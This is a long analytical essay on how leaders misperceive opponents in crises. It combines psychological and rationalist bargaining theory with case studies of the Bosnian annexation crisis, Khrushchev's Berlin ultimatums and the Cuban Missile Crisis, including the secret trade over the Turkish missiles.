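Leaders can misread each other even when they have no strong need to believe one thing or another. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that decision-makers fit new information into the theories and images they already have. This can be reasonable, since scientists do it too and nobody could interpret a diplomatic cable without some prior idea of who sent it. But he thought that leaders more often change their minds too slowly than too quickly. Contradictory evidence is also easier to explain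 away when it arrives in small pieces than all at once, so an opponent may not notice when a government hardens its position gradually.

Jervis also thought that leaders see other governments as more centralized and coordinated than they are, and so mistake a border commander's improvisation for a decision from the capital. Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott, writing on the psychology of nuclear brinkmanship, similarly warn that a leader who cannot control what other people do in a crisis must still decide how to respond, and may misjudge the opponent's motives.

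People who have spent weeks preparing a message tend to think its meaning is obvious, because they know which parts matter and forget that the recipient doesn't.

The Bosnian crisis of 1908–09 shows several of these problems. Austria-Hungary had administered Bosnia and Herzegovina since 1878, though they still nominally belonged to the Ottoman Empire. In September 1908 Austria-Hungary's foreign minister, Alois Aehrenthal, met the Russian foreign minister, Alexander Izvolsky, at a castle in Moravia. Izvolsky indicated that Russia would tolerate an annexation if Austria-Hungary supported letting Russian warships through the Turkish Straits. They made no agreed written record of the meeting.

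Aehrenthal left believing he had Russia's consent, and Austria-Hungary annexed the provinces three weeks later. Izvolsky was still touring Europe to win support for opening the Straits. He said he had expected more warning and a conference of the great powers to approve the changes. Aehrenthal had also assumed that Izvolsky spoke for the Russian government. Izvolsky had the tsar's approval, but he had not consulted the prime minister, Pyotr Stolypin, who objected strongly when he found out. Britain would not support the opening, so Russia had nothing to show for the deal, and Izvolsky began to demand a conference.

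The message that ended the crisis was much harder to misunderstand. In March 1909, Germany asked Russia to accept the annexation with a plain yes or no. It would treat an evasive answer as a refusal and let events take their course, which meant that Austria-Hungary might attack Serbia. Russia, which had not recovered from its defeat by Japan four years earlier, agreed within days, and Serbia gave way soon afterwards. Even then, German officials said they had offered Izvolsky a way out, while many Russians saw an ultimatum and a humiliation.

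*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, helps describe what went wrong in September. In their example from ancient Greece, Sparta may not know what Athens wants or how strong its navy is. It may mistake a rash act by an Athenian commander for Athenian policy. Or it may see a naval buildup accurately and consider it aggressive, while Athens thinks the ships only preserve the status quo and assumes that Sparta agrees. Aehrenthal and Izvolsky seem to have had this last problem, since both heard the same words and each thought the other understood them as he did.

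Historians rely on the accounts of Izvolsky and Aehrenthal, and one or both men may have lied rather than misunderstood the other. Izvolsky faced a furious public and an angry prime minister, so he had good reason to say that Aehrenthal had deceived him, whether or not he believed it. Aehrenthal had an equally good reason to say that Russia had agreed.

### Mistakes that rational leaders make

Motives to lie are central to *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), the best-known reply to the psychological accounts. James Fearon argued that because war is costly, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Rational leaders can still miss it because they have private information about their own side's strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it, or because one side cannot credibly promise to keep to the bargain.

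Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6 and would suffer losses worth 0.1 from fighting, so A expects 0.5 from a war. If B's losses would be 0.3, B expects 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 from fighting and will let A have up to 0.9. If B's losses would be only 0.05, B expects 0.35 and will let A have at most 0.65. In either case, both sides would prefer some settlement to war, but A doesn't know how large B's losses would be.

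A can demand 0.65 and be sure of getting it, or demand 0.9, which the weaker B will accept and the tougher B will answer with war. If *q* is the probability that B is tough, the larger demand has an expected value of 0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.5*q*, or 0.9 − 0.4*q*. This is more than 0.65 whenever *q* is below 62.5%. A rational leader may therefore make a demand that will *probably* lead to war. B can't solve the problem by announcing that it is tough, because a weak B would announce the same thing.

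The result depends heavily on how bad war would be. If A would lose 10 from war instead of 0.1, the larger demand makes sense only if *q* is below about 2.4%. A nuclear power that expected refusal to mean war would need to be almost certain that its opponent would yield. It could be less certain if it could back down after a refusal.

Ignoring a warning can be rational too. Suppose a leader is 90% sure that an opponent will yield, and the opponent then issues a warning that a resolute government would always give and a bluffing one would give half the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the opponent is resolute rises only from 10% to 18%. After three such warnings, each independent of the others, the chance is 47%, so the opponent is still slightly more likely to yield. A historian who knows that the opponent fought will find it hard to see those three warnings as weak evidence. But a leader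 who was still 90% sure after all three would be discounting them.

Private diplomacy can sometimes reveal a government's position even when that government makes no public commitment and faces no explicit penalty for sending the message. Robert Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* describes such a case, in which Germany gave Russia a noncommittal answer through diplomatic channels and Russia still learned Germany's position. Trager argues that an unwelcome answer may lead the recipient to look for new allies or prepare for a conflict. A government therefore has some reason not to give such an answer unless it means it.

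Fearon's argument makes wrong guesses much weaker evidence of bias, but it is hard to test on a single case. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Erik Gartzke pointed out that if war results from what leaders could not know, explaining any one war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Historians can show that the leaders were uncertain, but they would have been uncertain even if they had not fought.

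### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Studying only crises can make leaders seem worse at judging their opponents than they are. Suppose 100 leaders each challenge a target, and each correctly believes there is an 80% chance that the target will give in. Eighty targets give in quietly, and twenty resist, causing crises that scholars study. Someone who studies only those twenty will find that every challenger wrongly expected the target to give in, even though all 100 leaders judged the odds correctly.

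Some of Lebow's brinkmanship crises ended in success, but most of the cases that he and Stein later used to criticize deterrence were failures. They chose failures because these are easier to identify and better documented, and they accepted that the same pressures and errors might also exist where deterrence works. Domestic weakness may well be common among leaders who start reckless crises, but to show that it makes recklessness more likely, researchers would also need to know how many weak governments avoided such crises.

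Misperception doesn't always change what happens, either. Arthur Stein's *When Misperception Matters* (1982) criticized Snyder and Diesing for assuming that it does. If a government would stand firm whatever its opponent did, its beliefs about the opponent don't affect its choice. Stein added that a mistake can produce cooperation as well as conflict, and that scholars who study only crises will miss many of those cases. A game model in *Crisis Initiation and Misperception* gives a similar result. When hard-line players are mildly or moderately unhappy with the existing situation, misperception leads them to start crises they would otherwise have avoided. When they are very unhappy, they start a crisis whether or not they misperceive their opponent.

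Jervis accepted part of this criticism. In *War and Misperception* (1988), he argued that the Second World War would have happened even without misperception. Britain and France would have fought Hitler sooner, and Hitler would have fought in a way that gave Germany a better chance.

### Telling bias from ordinary uncertainty

The best evidence of bias would come from comparing people who had the same information but different needs. If diplomats and intelligence officers read the same cables as the leader and concluded that the opponent would fight, lack of information can't explain the leader's mistake. One correct dissenter is not enough, because in a large government somebody usually turns out to have been right. The dissenters would need to be right more often than the leaders across many crises, counting those where the dissenters wrongly predicted resistance.

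The direction of leaders' mistakes also matters. If the mistakes came only from uncertainty, leaders should overestimate their opponents about as often as they underestimate them, relative to what the evidence justified. Lebow's account instead predicts that leaders with the most to lose at home will be the most overconfident. The pattern he found is therefore harder to explain as purely rational behavior than the number of failed challenges is.

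Even this pattern has a rational explanation. In the example above, suppose that settling for 0.65 would cause political trouble at home that A's leader counts as a loss of 0.1. The leader will now make the larger demand as long as the chance of a tough opponent is below 87.5%, up from 62.5%. Domestic weakness has made the leader more willing to gamble without distorting any belief. Fearon considered such domestic explanations important, but set them aside to see what a purely rationalist account could explain.

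Leaders' private estimates of their chances would help separate these explanations. A desperate gambler admits that the plan will probably fail, while a leader with a motivated belief expects it to succeed and gives poor reasons. Estimates from several points in the same crisis would help more. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) see some indication that crises are most volatile early on, when neither side yet knows how the other will interpret its actions. If the problem is only missing information, each side's judgment should improve as the other's costly moves accumulate. Confidence that stays high throughout points to bias. Few leaders write down probabilities, however, and those who expect historians to read their papers have reason to be careful about what they record.

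## The Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961

Between 1958 and 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly threatened to end the Western powers' rights in Berlin by a set date, and each time he let the date pass or withdrew it. In private meetings he often told his allies how likely he thought war was, and their note-takers wrote it down, so historians can compare his threats with his expectations.

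The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union divided Berlin between them after the Second World War. The three Western sectors, West Berlin, lay about 100 miles inside communist East Germany. Western traffic reached them by three highways, three air corridors, railways and waterways. A Soviet blockade in 1948–49 failed because the Western powers supplied the city by air. Vasquez and Owsiak (2025), in *The Berlin Crises*, find no obvious role for atomic weapons in that crisis but a clearer one in the crisis that began in 1958.

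### The first ultimatum

*Khrushchev's November 1958 Berlin Ultimatum* contains Selvage's translation of the minutes of a meeting on 10 November 1958 at which Khrushchev explained his plan to Władysław Gomułka, the Polish leader. The Soviet Union would stop observing the agreements on Berlin and give East Germany control of the access routes. Western governments, which did not recognize East Germany, would then have to deal with its officials. Khrushchev expected them to respond with an economic blockade. He told a Polish minister that "war will not result from it" because Soviet missiles could now reach the United States.

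At this point Khrushchev was planning a fait accompli, and he told Gomułka that he would not approach the Western powers first. By 27 November he had turned the plan into a compellent threat. According to *The Berlin Ultimatum (November 27, 1958)*, from German History in Documents and Images, the Soviet note of that date gave the Western powers six months to demilitarize West Berlin and make it a "free city". Otherwise East Germany would take over the access routes, and if the West resisted by force, the Soviet Union and its allies would retaliate. Neither this ultimatum nor its successor is among the seven threats between nuclear powers in Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists, perhaps because Khrushchev was threatening to transfer authority and left it to the West to start any fighting.

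George and Smoke (1974) point out that the note had all the elements of a classical ultimatum (a demand, a time limit and a threat) but was ambiguous about the deadline. It could mean that the two sides had to reach an agreement within six months or only that they had to start talking, which gave both a way out. President Dwight Eisenhower said in a March 1959 broadcast that the United States would not give in to pressure, but the Western governments had already proposed a conference of foreign ministers. It opened in Geneva on 11 May with both German states present as observers, and the deadline of 27 May passed without any Soviet action.

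Khrushchev considered this a success. In June he told Walter Ulbricht, the East German leader, that he did not know whether he would ever sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany, which was to be the legal basis for the transfer. He called the prospect of one a "Damocles' sword" to hold over the West. Anastas Mikoyan, another Soviet leader, added that the Western powers had previously refused to discuss Berlin at all. The minutes, which Hope Harrison translated and published alongside Selvage's documents, also suggest that an empty threat can hurt a dictatorship too. Paul Scholz, an East German minister, complained that everyone in East Germany had expected something to happen on 27 May, and said it would be better not to name another date.

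Khrushchev agreed on 18 June not to set a time limit, but the next day he publicly gave the two German states a year and a half to draw up plans for reunification and a treaty. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had already offered to let the Western powers keep their rights in Berlin for one more year. The Western governments took these offers as new deadlines and called a recess. One East German delegate had been surprised that anyone could see the latest Soviet proposal as an ultimatum.

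### From Camp David to Vienna

Eisenhower had wanted progress at Geneva before he would meet Khrushchev, but American officials sent an invitation anyway, apparently through a misunderstanding. The two leaders met at Camp David in September 1959, and Khrushchev postponed the deadline. According to Zubok's *Khrushchev and the Berlin Crisis (1958-1962)* (1993), Khrushchev valued his personal relationship with Eisenhower more than anything he expected from the four-power summit planned for Paris in May 1960. Soviet intelligence had obtained Western papers indicating that Eisenhower would bring nothing new on Germany.

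Khrushchev broke up the Paris summit after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, but he still did not sign the treaty. He later told Ulbricht that signing it then would have made it look as if he had wrecked the summit in order to sign. He decided to wait for the next American president.

At a meeting in Moscow that November, Khrushchev said that if the West refused a settlement, he would have to sign a treaty in 1961 or lose much prestige. Ulbricht, who had long wanted a treaty, replied "nyet". In *Ulbricht and the Concrete 'Rose'*, Harrison (1993) found that Ulbricht feared a Western embargo, which the East German economy was too weak to withstand. He agreed only after Khrushchev promised that the Soviet Union and its allies would give East Germany whatever it needed.

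Khrushchev met the new president, John F. Kennedy, in Vienna in June 1961. Both had poor advice. The Soviet ambassador in Washington had said that Kennedy would retreat under pressure, and the State Department had told Kennedy to expect considerable flexibility from Khrushchev. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, more shrewdly told Kennedy that Khrushchev had been setting six-month deadlines for two and a half years and would already have gone to war if he had meant to. Kennedy refused to compromise, and Khrushchev gave him a new six-month ultimatum.

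| Deadline | What Khrushchev threatened | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May 1959, set in November 1958 | To give East Germany control of the access routes | The date passed during the Geneva talks |
| 12 to 18 months, set in June 1959 | To end Western occupation rights and sign a separate treaty | Khrushchev postponed it at Camp David |
| December 1961, set at Vienna in June | To sign a separate treaty, giving East Germany the access routes | Khrushchev withdrew it in October, two months after the Wall went up |

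### Kennedy's speech and the Wall

On 25 July Kennedy asked Congress for another $3.25 billion for defence, announced a larger army and said that the United States would fight for West Berlin if it had to. He committed himself to defending the Western garrison, access to West Berlin and the freedom of its people, but not free movement between the two halves of the city.

The United States, Britain and France had a joint group, code-named LIVE OAK, to plan how much force to use if East Germany blocked the roads. In October 1961, Kennedy approved an American sequence of responses that started with small probes along the route, followed by economic and diplomatic pressure, larger conventional operations and finally nuclear weapons. Each step would have given the Soviet Union another chance to yield, at a higher risk of a war that neither side wanted.

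Khrushchev answered Kennedy's speech with public threats of his own, but Zubok argues that the speech changed his view of the danger. In early August he told the leaders of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, that the United States was "a barely governed state". He thought that Kennedy was too weak to control the forces around him and that opponents would call him a coward if he pulled back. He said that John Foster Dulles used to go to the brink but would never have leapt over it. Schelling's theory predicts this fear of an opponent who may lose control. But Khrushchev was speaking to allies as he prepared to settle for less than he had promised, so he had a reason to emphasize the danger.

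By then East Germany urgently needed to stop people from leaving. More than 100,000 left in the first half of 1961, and another 30,000 in July. Khrushchev's aides joked that soon almost nobody would be left. Over 90% of those who fled went through Berlin, where they could still cross into the Western sectors. Many were skilled workers and professionals.

Ulbricht had been pressing for a closed border for months. At a press conference on 15 June, he said that "nobody has the intention of building a wall", although no one had mentioned a wall. The number of refugees rose sharply. Harrison thinks Ulbricht probably wanted to create a panic that would force Khrushchev to act, though she found no document that proves it.

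On 13 August East German forces closed the border with barbed wire, and a concrete wall followed. The barrier stood on the eastern side of the line, so the Western powers could remove it only by sending troops into the Soviet sector. They protested but did not intervene. Khrushchev had gone back to the fait accompli, over something the West had not promised to defend. The Wall did not depend on the cooperation of Western officials, who under a treaty would have had to choose every day whether to deal with East German guards.

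### The tanks at Checkpoint Charlie

The Wall did not settle how Western officials would enter East Berlin. On 22 October East German guards at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing in the city centre, demanded identification from an American diplomat on his way to the opera. The United States held that only Soviet officials had the right to check its personnel. General Lucius Clay, Kennedy's representative in the city, sent armed escorts and then tanks to the crossing. On 27 October Soviet tanks arrived, and about ten tanks on each side faced each other overnight at close range.

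According to Zubok, Khrushchev had received a mistaken intelligence report that Clay was about to storm the Wall, but did not believe that Kennedy was behind it. The two leaders settled the matter privately through Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington who was in touch with the president's brother Robert. Zubok writes that Khrushchev contacted Kennedy, while Robert Kennedy later recalled carrying a request from the president for the Soviet tanks to leave. On the morning of 28 October a Soviet tank backed up a few metres, an American tank did the same, and the rest gradually followed.

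The two sides pulled back in small steps, so neither had to trust the other very far. The Soviet tanks withdrew first, but the Americans quickly followed, and neither government had to present the withdrawal as a defeat. The stakes were also unusually small for the weapons involved, since the quarrel had begun over a diplomat's papers.

Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October in a speech to a Communist Party congress, ten days before the Soviet tanks arrived, so the standoff cannot explain his decision. Ulbricht seems to have known of it even earlier. In September he wrote to Gomułka that the socialist states were determined to conclude a treaty "sometime yet in this century".

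### Who yielded

Khrushchev did not get what he had demanded. Western troops stayed in West Berlin, the city did not become a "free city", and he never signed the treaty. But the Wall had solved the problem that made the demand urgent. When Ulbricht asked again for a treaty in February 1962, Khrushchev told him that closing the border had achieved "the maximum of what was possible" and that nothing was pushing them to a peace treaty.

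The Western powers also gave ground by tolerating a border through the middle of Berlin, after maintaining that all four occupying powers were responsible for the whole city. But they kept everything Kennedy had promised to defend, so each side could say that its main interest was safe. The ultimatum ended in something like a stalemate, while closing the border succeeded as a fait accompli. Much of the harm fell on East Germans, who could no longer leave.

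A treaty also carried economic risks. In August 1961 the Western governments agreed to embargo the whole Soviet bloc if West Berlin was cut off. The Hungarian leader János Kádár told his allies that 30% of Hungary's trade was with the West. Selvage argues that fear of an embargo was one reason Khrushchev gave up the treaty, though it was also a convenient excuse to give allies who did not want to pay for East Germany's survival. In 1958 Khrushchev had told Gomułka that a blockade would not matter.

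### What Khrushchev wanted

Historians disagree about why Khrushchev started the crisis. Marc Trachtenberg and others believe the main Soviet aim was to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. Soviet officials did worry about this. In October 1958 their ambassador in Bonn told Ulbricht that a joint effort could delay West Germany's military build-up by two or three years. But the fear had eased somewhat that summer, after de Gaulle cancelled a joint nuclear project with West Germany. According to the minutes of 10 November, Khrushchev spoke mostly about East Germany, and Selvage concludes that his central goal was Western recognition of that state.

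If West German weapons were the main issue, the pressure for a treaty should have continued after the Wall went up, because the Wall did nothing to limit them. But in February 1962 Khrushchev said that the pressure had gone. Trachtenberg's side can reasonably reply that in the autumn of 1961 American officials were offering to discuss limits on nuclear weapons for both German states, and that Khrushchev cited this as a reason to wait. In his later book *A Constructed Peace*, as summarized by Kirkus Reviews, Trachtenberg places the real settlement after the Cuban Missile Crisis and gives much of the credit to agreements within NATO.

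Harrison focuses on Ulbricht instead. Khrushchev mainly wanted to use West Berlin to get the West to accept East Germany, while Ulbricht wanted the city itself. East Germany depended on Soviet aid and troops, but its weakness gave Ulbricht influence over Khrushchev, who could not let it collapse. Ulbricht also controlled the border guards and could cause incidents without asking Khrushchev. A CIA historical essay that cites Harrison's work describes the Wall as almost wholly an East German project.

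That seems too strong. The proposal that East Germany presented as its own in September 1958, shortly before the crisis began, came from Soviet officials, who instructed the East German foreign ministry to draft it. Khrushchev resisted closing the border until the summer of 1961. In his memoirs he claimed that he had raised the plan with his ambassador and that a Soviet marshal had worked out the details, though he may have exaggerated his own part. Still, Ulbricht could not close the border without Soviet permission, and he never got his treaty. His influence was greatest in 1961, when the flow of refugees left Khrushchev with few alternatives.

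### Was it a bluff?

There is good evidence that Khrushchev was bluffing about the treaty. Zubok calls the first ultimatum "ninety percent improvisation", since Gromyko did not submit draft treaties until a month after the November speeches. Soon after the ultimatum, a Soviet intelligence officer told Vice-President Richard Nixon in a note not to worry, because there would be no war over Berlin. Khrushchev admitted in private that he might never sign.

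Others think war was close. *Nuclear Crises, 1961–1963*, a chapter in a biography of the American official Paul Nitze, describes the United States and the Soviet Union as very close to nuclear war in 1961 and again over Cuba. Harrison considers Berlin the greatest risk of direct American–Soviet hostilities since 1945.

Both views can be partly right. Suppose there was a 25% chance that Khrushchev would sign the treaty, and a 20% chance that signing it would lead to fighting over the access routes. The threat would then probably have been a bluff, but the risk of fighting would still have been 5%, before counting accidents such as a shot at Checkpoint Charlie. The Western plans were for an East German takeover of the routes, which never happened. They show how a war might have developed after a takeover, but give little evidence of how likely a takeover was.

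Khrushchev came to sound less sure that war would be avoided. In 1958 he assured the Poles that there would be no war. In February 1962 he told Ulbricht that he still believed a treaty would not lead to one, "but who can guarantee that?" He may have learned from Kennedy's response. But his opinion may also have changed very little, since he wanted to reassure the nervous Poles in 1958 and to restrain an impatient Ulbricht in 1962.

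## The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962

A year after the Berlin Wall went up, Khrushchev tried a much larger fait accompli. He sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, 90 miles from the United States, hoping to keep them secret until they were in place. American aircraft found them first, and the confrontation that followed became the standard example of nuclear chicken. American officials hid part of the settlement, so the usual account of how the crisis ended was wrong for a quarter of a century.

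### From discovery to blockade

In *Blundering on the brink*, Radchenko and Zubok (2023) used newly released Soviet documents to reconstruct the Soviet plan to put missiles in Cuba. They attribute it to Khrushchev's resentment of American assertiveness in Europe and his fear that Kennedy would invade Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. The commander of the Soviet missile forces visited the island and reported that palm trees would hide the missiles. Officers who surveyed the sites in July 1962 found that the trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart, but the news apparently never reached Khrushchev.

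A U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October, and Kennedy had the pictures two days later. He and a group of advisers known as ExComm debated in secret for a week. According to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010), they considered doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, an air strike, an invasion and a naval blockade. Theodore Sorensen, a White House aide, later told the Harvard Gazette (2007) that most of the advisers had wanted to bomb the sites and then invade. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, disagreed. Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) describes a private memorandum in which he urged Kennedy to consider trading American missile sites in Europe for the ones in Cuba.

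Kennedy chose the blockade, which he called a "quarantine" because a blockade counted as an act of war. Nobody could promise him that an air strike would destroy every missile, and a blockade gave Khrushchev time to back away. Kennedy announced it on television on 22 October. The blockade could keep more missiles out but could not remove those already in Cuba. By the night of 27 October, Soviet crews had all 24 launchers for the medium-range missiles ready, according to Vandenbroeck's *When The Past Does Not Go Away*, which reproduces much of Radchenko and Zubok's account.

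### The ships that had already turned back

On the morning of 24 October, ExComm expected American warships to stop two Soviet ships before noon. After hearing that the ships had turned round, Secretary of State Dean Rusk said, "We're eyeball to eyeball, and I think the other fellow just blinked."

Dobbs (2008), in *One Minute To Midnight*, plotted the ships' positions and found that both were already more than 500 nautical miles from the blockade line and heading home. Khrushchev had ordered his missile-carrying ships to turn back on the morning of 23 October, soon after Kennedy's speech. He let five ships close to Cuba continue, including one carrying nuclear warheads.

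Kennedy did not know this. When he read an angry letter that Khrushchev sent on 24 October, he concluded that the ships were "coming through", according to Unredacted. American eavesdroppers had picked up signs of the turn overnight, but they thought the evidence inconclusive and did not tell the Navy's plotting room until 10:40 that morning. Khrushchev had therefore given way on the shipments a day before Rusk's remark. He did so in response to Kennedy's announcement, when no American warship was nearby, and he had not yet given way on the missiles in Cuba.

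### Two letters from Khrushchev

Khrushchev first offered terms in a private letter on 26 October. He compared the crisis to a knotted rope that the two leaders were pulling from both ends, and warned that the knot might soon be too tight for them to untie. In the American embassy's translation, *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), he wrote that Cuba would no longer need Soviet military specialists if the United States promised not to invade Cuba or support an invasion, but he never said outright that he would remove the missiles.

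The next day, Khrushchev was more specific and more demanding. In his public *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, he offered to remove the weapons in Cuba that the United States considered offensive if it removed its nuclear-capable Jupiter missiles from Turkey. He also still wanted the United States to promise not to invade Cuba. Turkey bordered the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev asked why Americans had a right to security from nearby missiles if his own people did not.

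The annotated *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* describe President Kennedy's advisers as unsure which letter was the real offer. History News Network recounts the traditional story that Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, suggested accepting the first letter and ignoring the second. The president did that in public but answered both letters privately.

### Robert Kennedy's meeting with Dobrynin

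On the evening of 27 October, Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone. Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 over Cuba that day. Both men wrote reports of the meeting, and the reports differ on what Kennedy offered.

In *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962), Dobrynin reports Kennedy saying that if American planes began to return fire, a chain reaction would start that would be "very hard to stop". Kennedy said some generals, and others, were "itching for a fight". He wanted an answer the next day, but called this a request, not an ultimatum. Kennedy sounds tougher in his own *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962), where he says he told Dobrynin that if the Soviets did not remove the bases, "then we would remove them". In this account too, he denies giving an ultimatum,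 calling his words "just a statement of fact".

Dobrynin's and Robert Kennedy's reports both include a promise not to invade Cuba, although Kennedy's adds the condition that Cuba end its subversion elsewhere in Latin America. The reports differ on the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. According to Dobrynin, Kennedy said that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty in removing them, but needed four or five months and could say nothing publicly. Kennedy wrote in his memorandum that he had said there could be no "quid pro quo", and someone crossed out by hand the sentence that mentions four or five months.

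Later evidence supports Dobrynin's account. In *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A. F. Dobrynin* (1962), sent on 30 October, he reported that Kennedy had confirmed an "understanding" on the Turkish missiles. Sorensen, who edited Kennedy's diary for publication, admitted in 1989 that he had cut passages explicitly describing the Turkish missiles as part of the deal.

Robert Kennedy's warning closely resembles Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. He said that his brother might lose control of events, not that he would choose nuclear war. Khrushchev had already expressed the same fear during the Berlin crisis. But the message also contained a clear demand, a deadline, an assurance and a way to save face. Because Khrushchev received all of these along with the warning, it is hard to tell which of them persuaded him.

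Kennedy may not have needed to offer to remove the missiles from Turkey, because on 26 October Khrushchev had seemed willing to settle for an American promise not to invade Cuba. The historian Martin Sherwin, however, in an extract published by George Mason University, describes Khrushchev as desperate to avoid war but unwilling to give up the missiles in Cuba for nothing. On 28 October, Khrushchev announced that he would dismantle the missiles in Cuba.

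### Why the trade stayed secret

Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that announcing the removal of the Jupiters would "tear apart NATO". The NATO allies had jointly decided to put them in Turkey, and the Turks might conclude that the United States would bargain away their defence to protect itself. The Kennedys also worried about their careers. When Khrushchev tried to confirm the deal in writing, Robert Kennedy handed the letter back. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022), he told Dobrynin that publishing it could do "irreparable harm" to his political future. He feared an audience cost for making a concession, even though it helped to avoid a war.

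Khrushchev had less to gain from secrecy, since a public trade would have made his retreat look more like a bargain. But he could get the concession only by keeping it secret, and he could still cite it to his colleagues. Radchenko and Zubok, in the text that Vandenbroeck reproduces, believe Dobrynin had instructions to get Kennedy to use the word "agreement", so that Khrushchev could present the outcome in Moscow as an exchange. Khrushchev also feared that China would use a defeat in Cuba to challenge his leadership of the communist movement.

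Burr and Nuti found in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that only nine American officials knew of the deal at the time, and that Vice-President Lyndon Johnson was not one of them. Withdrawing missiles only from Turkey would have looked suspicious, so the administration withdrew those in Italy too, and told both allies that it was replacing obsolete weapons with missiles on submarines. Rusk and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara denied to Congress that there had been a trade.

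President Kennedy told his predecessors Dwight Eisenhower and Harry Truman that he had rejected a trade. He also helped two journalist friends with an article in the *Saturday Evening Post* that made Rusk's "blinked" remark famous. The article accused Stevenson of wanting "a Munich" because he had proposed trading bases. According to the historian Gregg Herken, Kennedy added that line to the draft himself, several weeks after agreeing to the trade.

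### Who won

The secret assurance made the outcome a trade rather than a Soviet retreat, but how good a trade it was depends on the starting point used for comparison.

| | Soviet missiles in Cuba | American missiles in Turkey | American promise not to invade Cuba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1962 | No | Yes | No |
| 21 October 1962 | Yes | Yes | No |
| After the settlement | No | No, from 1963 | Yes, with conditions |

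The Soviet Union came out of the crisis with two American concessions and everything it had possessed in early 1962. But it gave up the missiles it had in Cuba on 21 October, and their removal had been Kennedy's main demand. Kennedy's concessions did little to weaken the United States militarily. His advisers had argued during the crisis, before they needed a cover story, that the Jupiters were obsolete. Sechser and Fuhrmann's measure counts the American threat as a success but leaves out the concessions Kennedy made in return for the missiles' removal.

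In *Essence of Victory*, Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney used the crisis to study how people decide who won, and found that observers apply few objective criteria. The terms of a settlement can matter less than people's existing biases, how they experienced and framed the crisis, and how leaders managed public opinion. The "blinked" story fits this finding, since it made people remember the crisis for a test of nerve that never took place. However, Americans in 1962 did not know all the terms of the settlement, so they could have misjudged the winner without being biased. A better test would be whether people change their minds about the winner once they learn of the deal over Turkey.

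### What the leaders did not know or control

About 42,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, far more than American analysts estimated. According to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), Soviet nuclear warheads were on the island from 4 October to 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them there. Some were for short-range tactical weapons that could have struck an invading force. When McNamara learned about these at a conference many years later, he "went white", according to an interview in Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024).

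Sources disagree on whether Soviet officers in Cuba had the authority to fire nuclear weapons without asking Moscow. The Harvard Gazette reported that they did. The historian Serhii Plokhy also describes a dangerous delegation of launch authority in *Nuclear Folly*, according to Cockburn's (2021) review, *Defensive, Not Aggressive*. But Radchenko (2025), in *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, points out that the claim rests on draft instructions from 8 September that nobody signed or sent. On 22 October the Kremlin apparently prohibited its commander in Cuba, Issa Pliev, from using any nuclear weapon without its permission. Radchenko concludes that Pliev probably never had the authority, but stresses that this is not certain.

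Ignorance sometimes made war less likely. The Soviets stored the warheads for the medium-range missiles so far from the launchers that bringing the two together would have taken 14 to 24 hours, though a Soviet commander moved some of the warheads closer on 27 October. If Kennedy's advisers had known about the delay, those who wanted an air strike would have had a stronger case.

The most dangerous incidents happened on 27 October. Senior Soviet officers in Cuba ordered the U-2 shot down, and the pilot died. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, described this to Khrushchev as necessary. Robert Kennedy, speaking to Dobrynin that evening, seemed to think that Cubans had fired. In his letter of the same day, Khrushchev had assured the president that nobody could use the missiles in Cuba by accident because Soviet officers controlled them.

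A second U-2 strayed over the Soviet Union. Captain Charles Maultsby was collecting radioactive air samples near the North Pole when the northern lights kept him from navigating by the stars, and he lost his way (National Security Archive, 2008). He spent about an hour and a quarter in Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters tried to intercept him, and two American fighters armed with nuclear warheads took off to bring him home. McNamara heard about it more than an hour and a half after Maultsby had crossed the border. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step".

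Stories about these incidents often become embellished over time. An Air Force general recalled in 1975 that McNamara, on hearing about Maultsby, had shouted that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow, but the two governments only set up the hotline after the crisis.

During the crisis, American ships used practice depth charges to signal Soviet submarines to surface. The State Department had told Moscow about the signals, but nobody told the submarines' crews. The Americans didn't know that each of the four submarines carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular version of the story, told in National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man*, Valentin Savitsky, the captain of submarine B-59, wanted to fire his nuclear torpedo, and the senior officer Vasily Arkhipov saved the world by refusing to consent.

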